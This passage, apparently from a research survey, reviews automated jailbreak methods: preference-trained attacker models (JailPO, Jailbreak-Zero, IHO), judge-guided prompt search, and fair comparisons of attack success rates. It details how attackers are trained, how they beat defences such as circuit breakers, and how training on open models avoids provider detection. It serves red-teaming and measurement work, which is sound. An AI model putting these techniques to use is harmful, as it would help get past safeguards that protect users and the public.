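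3. Let the two duel, and update the counts.

If A has won three of four duels against B, there is a 19% chance that B is the better prompt. If A has won 30 of 40 against C, the chance that C is better is below one in a thousand. The algorithm will therefore mostly compare A with B rather than with C, even though A has won 75% of its duels against each.

The Prompt Duel Optimizer also periodically makes new candidates by altering the current best prompt. On 13 of 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, it did better than three other methods that work without correct answers, and better than no added prompt. Many of the gains were small, and on one logic task its prompt did worse than none (71.1% against 73.9%). Wu and colleagues also had judges pick the best of 50 prompts, either by comparing outputs or by scoring them from 1 to 5. Comparing found a better prompt than scoring in seven of eight tests.

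The judge's ability mattered more than the method of choosing pairs. After 15 rounds of 50 duels each, Double Thompson Sampling beat random pairing by only 0.04 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right one 85% and 89% of the time on two of the tasks, but only 59% of the time on a task about geometric shapes. In a test with 20 candidate prompts for that task, a perfect judge found the best one within four rounds, but with Llama as the judge, the top-ranked prompt stayed around sixth to eighth best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time on the same task, and using it as the judge produced better prompts.

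Wu and colleagues argue that a rival method, which compares the current prompt with one new prompt and immediately drops the loser, is brittle because it has no plan for exploring alternatives when the judge is noisy. The same criticism applies to the hill climbing of Zhang and colleagues, which has the same structure. A pool of prompts with recorded wins would be less brittle but would need many more queries. Fifteen rounds came to 750 duels, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 queries for a whole attack.

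A duelling bandit also needs many different inputs, such as the website's recipes, so that it can average its wins across them. An attacker with one harmful request has only one input, so the method is better suited to finding a template that works on many requests than a suffix that works on one.

### Elo ratings and debates

Chess players don't all play each other either, and the Elo system ranks them from the games they do play. DEEVO, the method that Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Tournament of Prompts*, propose, does the same for prompts. Every prompt starts with a rating of 1,000. When prompt $i$ meets prompt $j$, its expected result is

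$$e_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Its rating then changes by

$$r_i' = r_i + K(s_i - e_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K = 32$, a prompt gains 16 points for beating an equal. A prompt rated 1,000 that beats one rated 1,200 had an expected result of 0.24, so it gains about 24 points, and would have lost about 8 had it been beaten.

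DEEVO uses these ratings as the fitness scores of a genetic search. A language model decides each match after arguing over the two outputs for three rounds. Another call uses the record of the argument to combine the strong points of both prompts into a new one. Some places in each generation are reserved for new prompts, because old prompts with high ratings would otherwise crowd them out.

On a set of customer-service conversations, DEEVO's prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for a plain prompt. When Nair and colleagues replaced the debate with a single verdict, accuracy fell to 74.1%, slightly below the 74.5% from telling the model to reason step by step. Nearly all of DEEVO's advantage over the step-by-step prompt therefore came from the debate. The debate also gives the rewriting step more information, so better verdicts may not fully explain the gain.

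The Elo ratings probably contributed little. Nair and colleagues report correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 between ratings and accuracy and call the relationship meaningful, but correlations that small explain only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. With five generations and one match per prompt in each, each rating is based on at most five matches. Singhal and colleagues also tried Elo ratings in PrefPO, and the success rate on their hard instructions was 81.1% with them and 82.4% without. They suspect that single verdicts are too weak a signal to rank prompts.

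### How far a judge's choice can be trusted

Judges that give scores often produce ties, and using comparisons instead greatly reduces the problem. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. Two answers to the same question got the same score about two-thirds of the time.

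Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with the option of calling a tie. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's scores had tied although the reference ratings favoured one answer. GPT-5 chose a side in 97.9% of those and was right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison evidently captured differences that the scores did not. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest gaps in reference ratings to 94.1% for the largest.

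Comparisons are not always better, however. Landesberg found that, after accounting for token use, judges picking the best of four answers did worse by comparing every pair than by plain scoring.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after having both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The figure was above 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs and reached 56% for one, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Making the models always pick the most likely token reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

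Rewording the instructions also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. GPT-4o mini favoured the answer listed first on 21 of the 29 pairs, but Yagubyan points out that the model had also written those answers and may have preferred its own work. The two judges agreed with each other on 22 pairs. On average, 11 votes were needed for a 95% chance that the majority would match the verdict of all 50, and for the least stable pairs even 50 votes were too few.

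The two studies conflict less than it seems. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so many of the forced choices were between answers of about the same quality. Landesberg's 3,662 pairs all had a difference for the judge to find. Direct comparison recovers real differences that a coarse scale hides, but it also produces confident-looking verdicts where there is no difference. Yagubyan's study used only 29 pairs, and both of its judges are minor OpenAI models, so its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

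Hill climbing depends mostly on verdicts about small differences. The earlier formula for average progress, $g = qa - (1-q)b$, gives an idea of how much accuracy it takes. Suppose again that one change in five helps and that all steps are equally large, and let the judge be equally accurate on good and bad changes:

| Judge's accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Net steps per comparison |
|---|---|---|
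| 66.3% | Smallest quality gaps | −0.14 |
| 78.5% | All tied pairs | −0.02 |
| 94.1% | Largest quality gaps | 0.14 |

At the accuracy GPT-5 showed on small differences, the search would move away from its goal. As before, treating all steps as equal overstates the damage, but 78.5% is still less useful than it sounds for guiding a search that makes random changes.

There is little direct evidence on using judges that compare replies for jailbreaks. Singhal, Wu, Nair and their colleagues all worked on harmless tasks. The closest test in an attack is *Learning to Inject*, but its outside model compared suffixes, not replies. An easy experiment would be to have TAP's evaluator compare replies instead of scoring them. Landesberg's results suggest that this would help when two different replies would otherwise get the same score.

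### JailPO: learning from what worked on Llama 2

Developers use preference optimization to make models safer. They collect two outputs for the same input, label one as better, and train the model to make that output more likely than the other. The method works equally well when the labels are chosen for the opposite purpose. In *JailPO*, presented at AAAI in 2025, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) say that as far as they know nobody had applied preference optimization to jailbreaks before.

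JailPO trains two attacker models, both built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One rewrites a harmful question in more roundabout language, and the other writes templates to put around a question. The training has five steps:

1. **Imitate.** GPT-3.5 produces ten variations of each of 522 questions and 78 hand-written templates. The attacker models learn to produce similar text by ordinary fine-tuning.
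2. **Propose.** For each original question or template $x$, the attacker model writes ten candidates $y_1, \dots, y_{10}$.
3. **Test.** A safety-trained copy of Llama 2 receives each candidate several times. A small classifier $S$ returns 1 for each reply that answers the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the candidate's score is the sum.
4. **Pair.** For two candidates with the same $x$, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred output $y_w$ and the other the rejected output $y_l$.
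5. **Train.** The attacker model learns from the pairs by SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a method that developers also use for ordinary alignment.

SimPO first gives each output a reward, which is its average log-probability per token under the attacker model $\pi$, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ matters because a longer text nearly always has a lower total probability. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, if the preferred prompt has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 and the rejected one has 20 tokens with an average of −1.4, the totals are −40 and −28. The totals would suggest that the model favours the rejected prompt, even though the preferred one has the higher average.

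The loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \beta),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The margin $\beta$ is the lead that the preferred output should have. With $r_w = -1.0$, $r_l = -1.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the lead is 0.4, which is 0.1 more than the margin. Since $\sigma(0.1)$ is about 0.525, the loss is about 0.64. If the two rewards were equal, the loss would be 0.85, and if training widened the lead to 1.0, it would fall to 0.40. Training adjusts the attacker model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which makes it more likely to write the kind of prompt that got answers from Llama 2.

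JailPO's preferences come entirely from the classifier's scores, and no model compares two prompts or two replies. Turning scores into pairs loses information, because a candidate that worked five times out of five and one that worked once both count simply as "better" than one that never worked. Ties are also a problem. If Llama 2 refuses two candidates every time, both score zero, and the published rule would label one as better for no reason. Li and colleagues used 6,000 of the 23,490 pairs that their question candidates could form, so they may have left such ties out.

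They tested JailPO on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The attacker could send the rewritten question alone, send it inside a template from the second model, or start with the question and add a template only after a refusal. In each cell, the first number is the success rate per attempt and the second is the success rate per question after three rounds:

| Target model | Rewritten question | Question in a template | Template only after a refusal |
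|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.3% / 5.6% | 6.2% / 12.7% | 4.2% / 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% / 56.8% | 55.6% / 72.0% | 39.2% / 72.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.2% / 50.7% | 24.6% / 37.6% | 27.3% / 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% / 17.7% | 15.2% / 25.0% | 11.7% / 36.2% |

The attack success rates on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are modest. Llama 2 supplied all the training feedback, yet it refused about 94% of the best prompts, and three rounds of attack failed on about 85% of the questions. Attacks succeeded far more often on Mistral, which JailPO never trained against, but Mistral also answered 20% of the plain requests without any attack. The combined method has the highest success rate per question partly because each of its rounds can use two calls to the target.

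Repeated attempts also helped less than expected from the per-attempt success rates. If each attempt succeeded independently 55.6% of the time, three attempts would break Mistral on 91% of questions. Three attempts actually broke it on 72%, because some questions are much harder than others and a new prompt often fails on the same ones.

A reply counts as a success here if the classifier labeled it as answering the prompt, but a second classifier often gave a different label. The second classifier put the combined method's success rate on GPT-3.5 at 48.7% of questions, compared with 36.2% from the first. Li and colleagues also used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to rate how dangerous the replies were. Templates got more answers than rewritten questions did, but Llama Guard rated about 12% of the replies to templates as high-risk, compared with about 31% of the replies to rewritten questions.

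Preference training, which gives JailPO its name, accounts for very little of its success. Li and colleagues measured each stage on the three open models. Imitating GPT-3.5's rewrites raised the success rate per attempt by an average of 14 percentage points over plain requests. Preference training then added between 0.2 and 4.3 points, with an average of 2.1. Li and colleagues report an average of 2.44, which doesn't match their table. The smallest gain was for rewritten questions on Llama 2, where the rate rose from 3.06% to 3.26%, which could easily be chance.

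A likely reason is that Llama 2 complied too rarely. If a question gets through 3% of the time, most candidates never succeed, and the pairs contain few successes to learn from. Li and colleagues also tried scoring the templates with Vicuna or Mistral, which should have produced more successes. But the trained attacker then did worse on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, perhaps because templates that work on an easy target can fail on a harder one.

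### Attackers trained by direct preference optimization

More recent attackers use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that SimPO simplifies. DPO keeps a frozen copy $\pi_0$ of the attacker model as it was before training and measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from it. For a preferred prompt $p^+$ and a rejected prompt $p^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right),$$

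where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred prompt twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss falls to 0.41. SimPO does without the frozen copy and relies on the length correction and the margin instead.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a simpler version of its attack that does not train the attacker, on preferences or otherwise. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, writes 1,000 varied prompts for each harmful behaviour. The attack tests these prompts on smaller open models and sends the 30 that work best to the real target. It counts as successful if any of the 30 works.

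Hu and colleagues tested preference training separately. They defined harm by the 14 categories of Llama Guard's safety policy, such as violent crimes or privacy, instead of a fixed list of requests. For each category, Gemma wrote 20,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered each of them five times, and Llama Guard classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Prompts counted as successful and became preferred examples only if all five replies were unsafe. Prompts with at most three unsafe replies became rejected examples.

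On Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the average success rate per prompt from 21.1% to between 48% and 56%, depending on how Hu and colleagues selected the pairs. They trained only on the nine categories where Gemma already succeeded more than 10% of the time, but the attacker also improved on the other five. With more than about 3,000 pairs per category, its results on those five began to fall because it was learning tricks specific to the training categories.

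The attacker's prompts also tended to be repetitive. The version with the highest success rate, 56.2%, covered slightly fewer topics than Gemma had before training. When Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a larger set of pairs, the number of topics nearly doubled and the success rate dropped only to 52.5%. That is probably a good tradeoff for a developer who wants to find a model's weaknesses.

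Hu and colleagues then trained the target to refuse the attacker's successful prompts, retrained the attacker against the improved target, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the untrained attacker's from 21.1% to 13.7%. Safety training on known attacks helped, but the retrained attacker still succeeded more often against the improved target than the untrained attacker had against the original.

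These gains are far larger than JailPO's. Gemma started with a success rate of 21%, so the pairs contained thousands of real successes. The gap between five unsafe replies and three or fewer also made the labels more reliable. But some of the improvement may not be real, because Llama Guard both labelled the training pairs and measured the result. The attacker could have learned to elicit replies that Llama Guard wrongly flags.

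The method also needs 100,000 replies from the target for each category before training begins, because it uses 20,000 prompts with five replies each. That is practical on an open model that the attacker runs, but a commercial provider would probably notice so many queries.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* presents an attack called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), in which the attacker is a masked diffusion model. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually, in any order. It can therefore take the harmful behaviour as given and fill in a 32-token prompt to go with it, so it needs no hand-written instructions on how to attack.

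In each cycle of IHO, the attacker writes prompts for a set of training requests, the target answers, and a judge scores each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Prompts with high-scoring replies become the preferred examples for a round of DPO, and those with low-scoring replies become the rejected ones. The improved attacker then writes the next set of prompts, so it can succeed on requests where earlier versions always failed. JailPO couldn't do this because it has only one round of preference training.

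The researchers trained on 60 requests and tested on 40 others, with 512 attempts for each. The column for the untrained attacker comes from an earlier attack with the same diffusion model, which used longer prompts, so the difference isn't due to the training alone:

| Target model | Untrained attacker | Trained with IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 25% | 72% |
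| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and a detector | 20% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 23% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 23% | 53% |

Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output, and both kinds of adversarial training expose the model to simulated attacks. Training the attacker on preferences roughly doubled or tripled its success rate against these defences. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points because there were only 40 requests, but most of the gains are larger than chance would explain.

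The evidence of real learning is also better here than for the comparison attack on text or most of the attacks that Beyer and colleagues tested. In the IHO experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the judge's scores for new prompts rose steadily from one cycle to the next, so later prompts were better on average, at least by those scores.

The researchers also tested a commercial system, GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model whose provider also runs a content filter. (OpenAI had suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had research access for such tests.) With 128 attempts per request, the untrained attacker succeeded on 27.5% of requests. An attacker trained on GLM itself reached 85.0%, and one trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B reached 92.5%. If both were tested on the same 40 requests, they differ by only three, so training on Qwen was not necessarily better. But it worked well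 enough that an attacker can do all the training on an open model, where GLM's provider can't see it.

Qwen's usefulness as a training target seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who got their best results by training against the more resistant Llama 2. The IHO researchers suggest that attacks on Qwen succeeded more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. In their other tests, transfer worked best between models that were about equally hard to attack, and an attacker trained on an easy target did badly against a hard one. The right difficulty for a training target therefore depends on the model the attacker is ultimately meant to break.

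An attacker trained against a judge will also learn the judge's mistakes, so one of the researchers read a sample of the flagged replies without knowing which attack had produced them. They used the share that was actually harmful, $\hat p$, to correct the success rates. A request with $K$ flagged replies counts as jailbroken with probability $1-(1-\hat p)^K$. The corrected rates were lower, especially for the model with circuit breakers, but IHO still succeeded much more often than the untrained attacker.

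The correction may still be too generous. If 30% of flagged replies are really harmful, a request with five of them counts as 83% jailbroken. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. But the judge may misclassify all five replies to a particular request for the same reason, and the true figure for that request would then be zero.

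## Success rates of the different methods under equal conditions

Nobody seems to have tested comparison-guided search against other text-only attacks under the same conditions. Published success rates can't be compared directly because the experiments differ in too many ways.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison. An earlier paper reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 31% for GCG and 89% for a simple attack that only varies the settings a model uses to pick its words. But GCG got one reply per request, while the simple attack generated 392 and kept the most promising. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, an attack has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

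### What has to match

The number of tries can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model set to answer very randomly. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries.

The requests also have to be the same. In that earlier study, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the 160 plain requests on the first try. When Li and colleagues sent it plain requests from AdvBench, it answered 0.26%. The two studies used different judges, but the gap is probably mainly because many of the 160 requests are harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

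A fair test has to use the same target version, settings, and starting prompt for every method. A better starting suffix alone raised random search's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 50% to 100%.

The helper model that writes an attack's prompts also affects its success rate, which is easy to overlook. When He and colleagues replaced AutoDAN's 7-billion-parameter helper with another of the same size, its average success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. A fair test should therefore use the same helper for every attack and count the calls to it separately.

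### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

*Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, comes closest to comparing the methods under equal conditions. It limited eleven published attacks to 100 calls to the target per request, including calls made during an attack's warm-up phase. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, the two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, all set to pick their most likely token. The requests came from two standard collections, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

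Three of the attacks use fixed templates, and Best-of-N relies on random variation. The other seven have a helper model write or alter prompts. They include ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, and Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a varied collection of prompts. These are the success rates per request on JailbreakBench, averaged over the five targets:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
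|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

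The ranking below ReNeLLM depends on the call budget. PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP beats Best-of-N with up to ten calls, matches it at 30 and does worse after that, although Best-of-N does not adapt its prompts to the target's replies. CodeAttack, a fixed-template attack, reaches a 91.2% success rate with its eight templates, beating every method except ReNeLLM while using at most eight calls and no helper model.

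ReNeLLM saves calls to the target by making more calls to its helper. To jailbreak 60% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, it needed one call to the target and 17.5 calls to the helper per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 helper calls. Which is better depends on whether the attacker is more worried about cost or about being noticed.

He and colleagues checked the stability of the results by resampling the requests 2,000 times. The broad pattern held, but some attacks' confidence intervals overlapped at particular budgets, so small gaps in the table mean little. The check doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or for randomness in the attacks.

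An equal budget also doesn't ensure that each attack performs as well as it can. PAIR refined one prompt over up to 100 rounds here, whereas "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries", which introduced PAIR, recommends many short conversations. The original AutoDAN needs log-probabilities, so the version that ran on GPT-4o must have used a weaker signal. Rainbow Teaming jailbroke gpt-oss-120b on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests but on none of the 200 from HarmBench. This gap looks more like a fault in one of the runs than a real difference between the requests.

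In a second test, with 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, He and colleagues ran some of the attacks on newer models. The results differed enough from the earlier ones that a ranking on one generation of models is evidently a poor guide to the next. ReNeLLM, which had been nearly unbeatable on older models, succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-5 and 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP did better on both, with 50% and 43%. ReCode, the team's own combination of three prompt changes, reached 85% and 46%.

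### Where comparison-guided search would rank

He and colleagues don't describe any of the eleven attacks as guided by comparisons. The original Rainbow Teaming seems to have used a judge that compares replies in pairs, but He and colleagues don't say whether their version kept it. Even if it did, the comparisons would come from an outside judge rather than from the target.

The search by Zhang and colleagues would be easy to add to the tests in *Fair ASR*, with each comparison counted as a call to the target. For now, the two studies share only some target models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search succeeded on every request with an average of 32.4 calls. In *Fair ASR*, Best-of-N reached 95% on the same model with an average of 32.8 calls, and ReNeLLM reached 100% with 2.9. The requests and judges differed, and the search by Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of a prompt already tailored to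 a model.

TAP reached 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with at most 20 calls, while the comparison search needed up to 200 to reach 40% on the older Sonnet 4. These figures aren't enough to rank the attacks, but they don't suggest that comparisons save calls. A defender measuring how exposed a model is should also test attacks that need fewer calls.

### How a judge's mistakes inflate success rates

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single replies. If a judge catches a share $t$ of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless replies, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues write, the expected measured rate is

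$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

If attacks succeed against two models at a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly, the measured rates can still differ. On the first model, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes ($t = 0.76$, $f = 0.16$), so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those shares are 90% and 30% ($t = 0.90$, $f = 0.30$), so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

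When Andriushchenko and colleagues read through their results, they found that about 20% of GPT-4's verdicts on Claude 2.1 were false positives, compared with less than 5% on other models.

False positives add up over a search, which stops at the first flagged reply. Suppose an attack can really jailbreak 20% of requests and gets only harmless replies to the rest. If the judge catches every real success and its mistakes are independent, the measured success rate per request is:

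| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 27.6% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 27.6% | 70.7% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 52.1% | 99.5% |

Chao and colleagues measured false-positive rates between 4% and 23% for six judges, on 100 replies of which about half were jailbreaks. These rates clearly don't apply to every reply. If they did, any attack with 100 calls would look almost perfect, but in *Fair ASR*, GPTFuzzer made about 9,600 calls to gpt-oss-120b on JailbreakBench and the judge flagged only six replies. Judges rarely mistake a flat refusal for a jailbreak, so most false positives must come from odd, evasive or half-compliant replies, which some attacks produce much more often than others.

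Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) studied these harder cases in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, kept only the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By their counts, 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper gives this share as 78%, but it seems to have swapped the harmful and non-harmful percentages. The labellers counted any real attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work, so the low figure isn't due to a strict standard.

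Four other judges then assessed a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they were right only a little more than half the time. Judges are probably more accurate than this in general, since one judge had already mistaken every harmless reply in the sample for a harmful one. Adding more judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. When three judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too.

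The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to the lowest when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. Their version of Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 variations per request, which gave the judge many more chances to err than the 100 calls in *Fair ASR*. Still, false positives could have caused Best-of-N's rise to second place in *Fair ASR*, and nobody has checked those replies by hand.

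Multiplying by that share can overcorrect, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have produced a real jailbreak. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

Using a different judge doesn't always change the measured success rate much. CodeAttack sends the same eight prompts each time, and He and colleagues scored it with two judges on the same requests. On gpt-oss-20b, its success rate was 89% with Llama Guard 4 and 86% with GPT-4o. On gpt-oss-120b, it was 82% with Llama Guard 4 and 76% with GPT-4o.

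### Does GCG jailbreak Llama 2 0% or 54% of the time?

Li and colleagues compared JailPO, their attacker trained on preferences, with GCG and reported that GCG never succeeded on Llama 2 7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on the chat version of that model, a figure they took from the 2023 version of a paper by Chao and colleagues. The 2024 version of that paper gives 2%.

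| | 0% | 54% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Judge | Two small classifiers | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
| Search | 10,240 queries for all requests together | Not given in the table | About 256,000 queries for each request |
| Target's temperature (randomness) | 0.7 | Not given in the table | 0 |

Li and colleagues report 0% both per attempt and per request after three rounds, so the counting method doesn't explain the result. The judges are also an unlikely cause, because both classifiers found successes on Llama 2 for every other attack in the comparison.

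The amount of search is a much better explanation. GCG normally tests 512 candidates per round, so 10,240 queries would allow 20 rounds, while Chao and colleagues ran 500 rounds for every request. The suffixes that Li and colleagues used also did very little on other models. They succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Vicuna, compared with 5.6% for plain requests. On Llama 2, the model they were built for, they did slightly worse than no attack, so GCG had evidently not found a working suffix.

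Search length doesn't explain the drop from 54% to 2%, because the 2% came from a full-length search. The change of judge from GPT-4 to Llama Guard explains part of it. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-4 catches 93% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. At those error rates, a measured 54% implies a true rate of about 49%. Llama Guard misses nearly half of real jailbreaks, so its figure should have been about 30%. The rest of the drop must come from differences in the requests, from settings such as the system prompt, or from the judges having different error rates on GCG's replies.

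The 54% is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues originally reported, so GCG can get past Llama 2's refusals under some conditions. None of the three figures is GCG's definitive success rate on this model. The 0% shouldn't count as evidence that JailPO is the stronger attack, especially since JailPO's rate on Llama 2 was only 3% to 6% per attempt.

### Does richer feedback save calls?

Comparing replies can break ties between TAP's scores, and so can a more detailed score. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tries the second approach. Its attack, JSB, uses a judge called Jev that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. In a single call, Jev estimates whether a reply refuses or complies, and how relevant, specific and complete it is. JSB uses these estimates to decide whether to refine a prompt, change strategy or restart from the best result so far.

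They gave every attack the same helper model and ten calls to the target, and scored the results with judges that hadn't guided any of the searches. The first row averages five open models, and each model faced 100 AdvBench requests:

| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 58.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 22% | 62% | 66% |
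| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 4% | 15% | 19% |

JSB's lead on the open models is too large to be chance, but its four-point leads on Gemini and Claude could be. JSB also seems to need fewer calls than TAP. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it reached 14% with five calls, about what TAP reached with ten. JSB kept its lead when a weaker helper model, Vicuna-13B, wrote the prompts. Its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%.

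It is less clear that the detailed feedback is responsible. JSB also has its own list of strategies and rules for switching between them, and Tan and colleagues report no version that keeps these but replaces the feedback with a single score. A better judge could also help without improving the search. JSB submits only one prompt per request for final scoring, and if no prompt reaches its stopping threshold, it submits the one that Jev rated highest. An attack with a poorer judge might find an equally good prompt but not select it.

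Running the same search with each kind of feedback, including a choice between two replies, would show how much the feedback matters.

### Does it help to choose better among known jailbreaks?

An attacker could also learn which existing prompts work instead of searching for new ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats 70 known jailbreaks as the arms of an ordinary bandit problem, with a yes-or-no reward after each try. The algorithms learned on 9,036 requests, with one call per request, and were then tested with 1,239 new requests on 15 open models.

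Thompson sampling, the best of the algorithms that received only the results of their own choices, raised the average success rate by about 37 percentage points over picking jailbreaks at random. It was most useful on models with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, it reached a 49% success rate, compared with 6% for the jailbreak that did best across all models.

The much-quoted average success rate of 97% allows five tries per request. It also depends on easy requests, since the models answered about 44% of them with no jailbreak. The judge was right about 95% of the time on a test set, so five tries gave it several chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful jailbreak.

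Learning which jailbreaks to use saves calls only if the attacker has many requests. It took 9,036 calls, while trying all 70 jailbreaks on every training request would have taken over 630,000. But for someone with 50 harmful requests, 9,036 calls is about 180 per request before the real attack begins, nearly as many as Zhang and colleagues allowed for an entire search. Learning on a related open model avoids most of these calls to the target. Choices learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model worked on 87% of requests on the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than learning on the larger model directly. Transfer to Grok, a closed model, was much weaker, at 21%.

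A simpler method might do as well. With the same 9,036 calls, an attacker could try each jailbreak on 129 requests and keep the best one, which would measure each success rate to within about 9 percentage points. In a test by Shukla and colleagues, this method reached 5.1%, against 67.2% for Thompson sampling, but they had chosen the order of the requests to mislead it. They report no test with the requests in random order.

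### Which comparisons are like for like

The table below sorts the main comparisons by whether their conditions match well enough to rank the attacks.

| Comparison | What matches | What doesn't | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in *Fair ASR* at the same budget | Requests, targets, judge, target calls | Helper calls; how well each attack's settings suit it | Yes, for target calls |
| JSB and TAP at ten calls | Requests, targets, helper model, final judges, target calls | Feedback, strategies and search rules all differ | Yes for the whole attacks, no for the feedback alone |
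| Thompson sampling and random choice | Jailbreaks, test requests, targets, judge | 9,036 learning calls | Only if the learning calls are free |
| Comparison and log-probability searches by Zhang and colleagues | Requests, targets, judges | Something unexplained on GPT-4.1 mini | Mostly |
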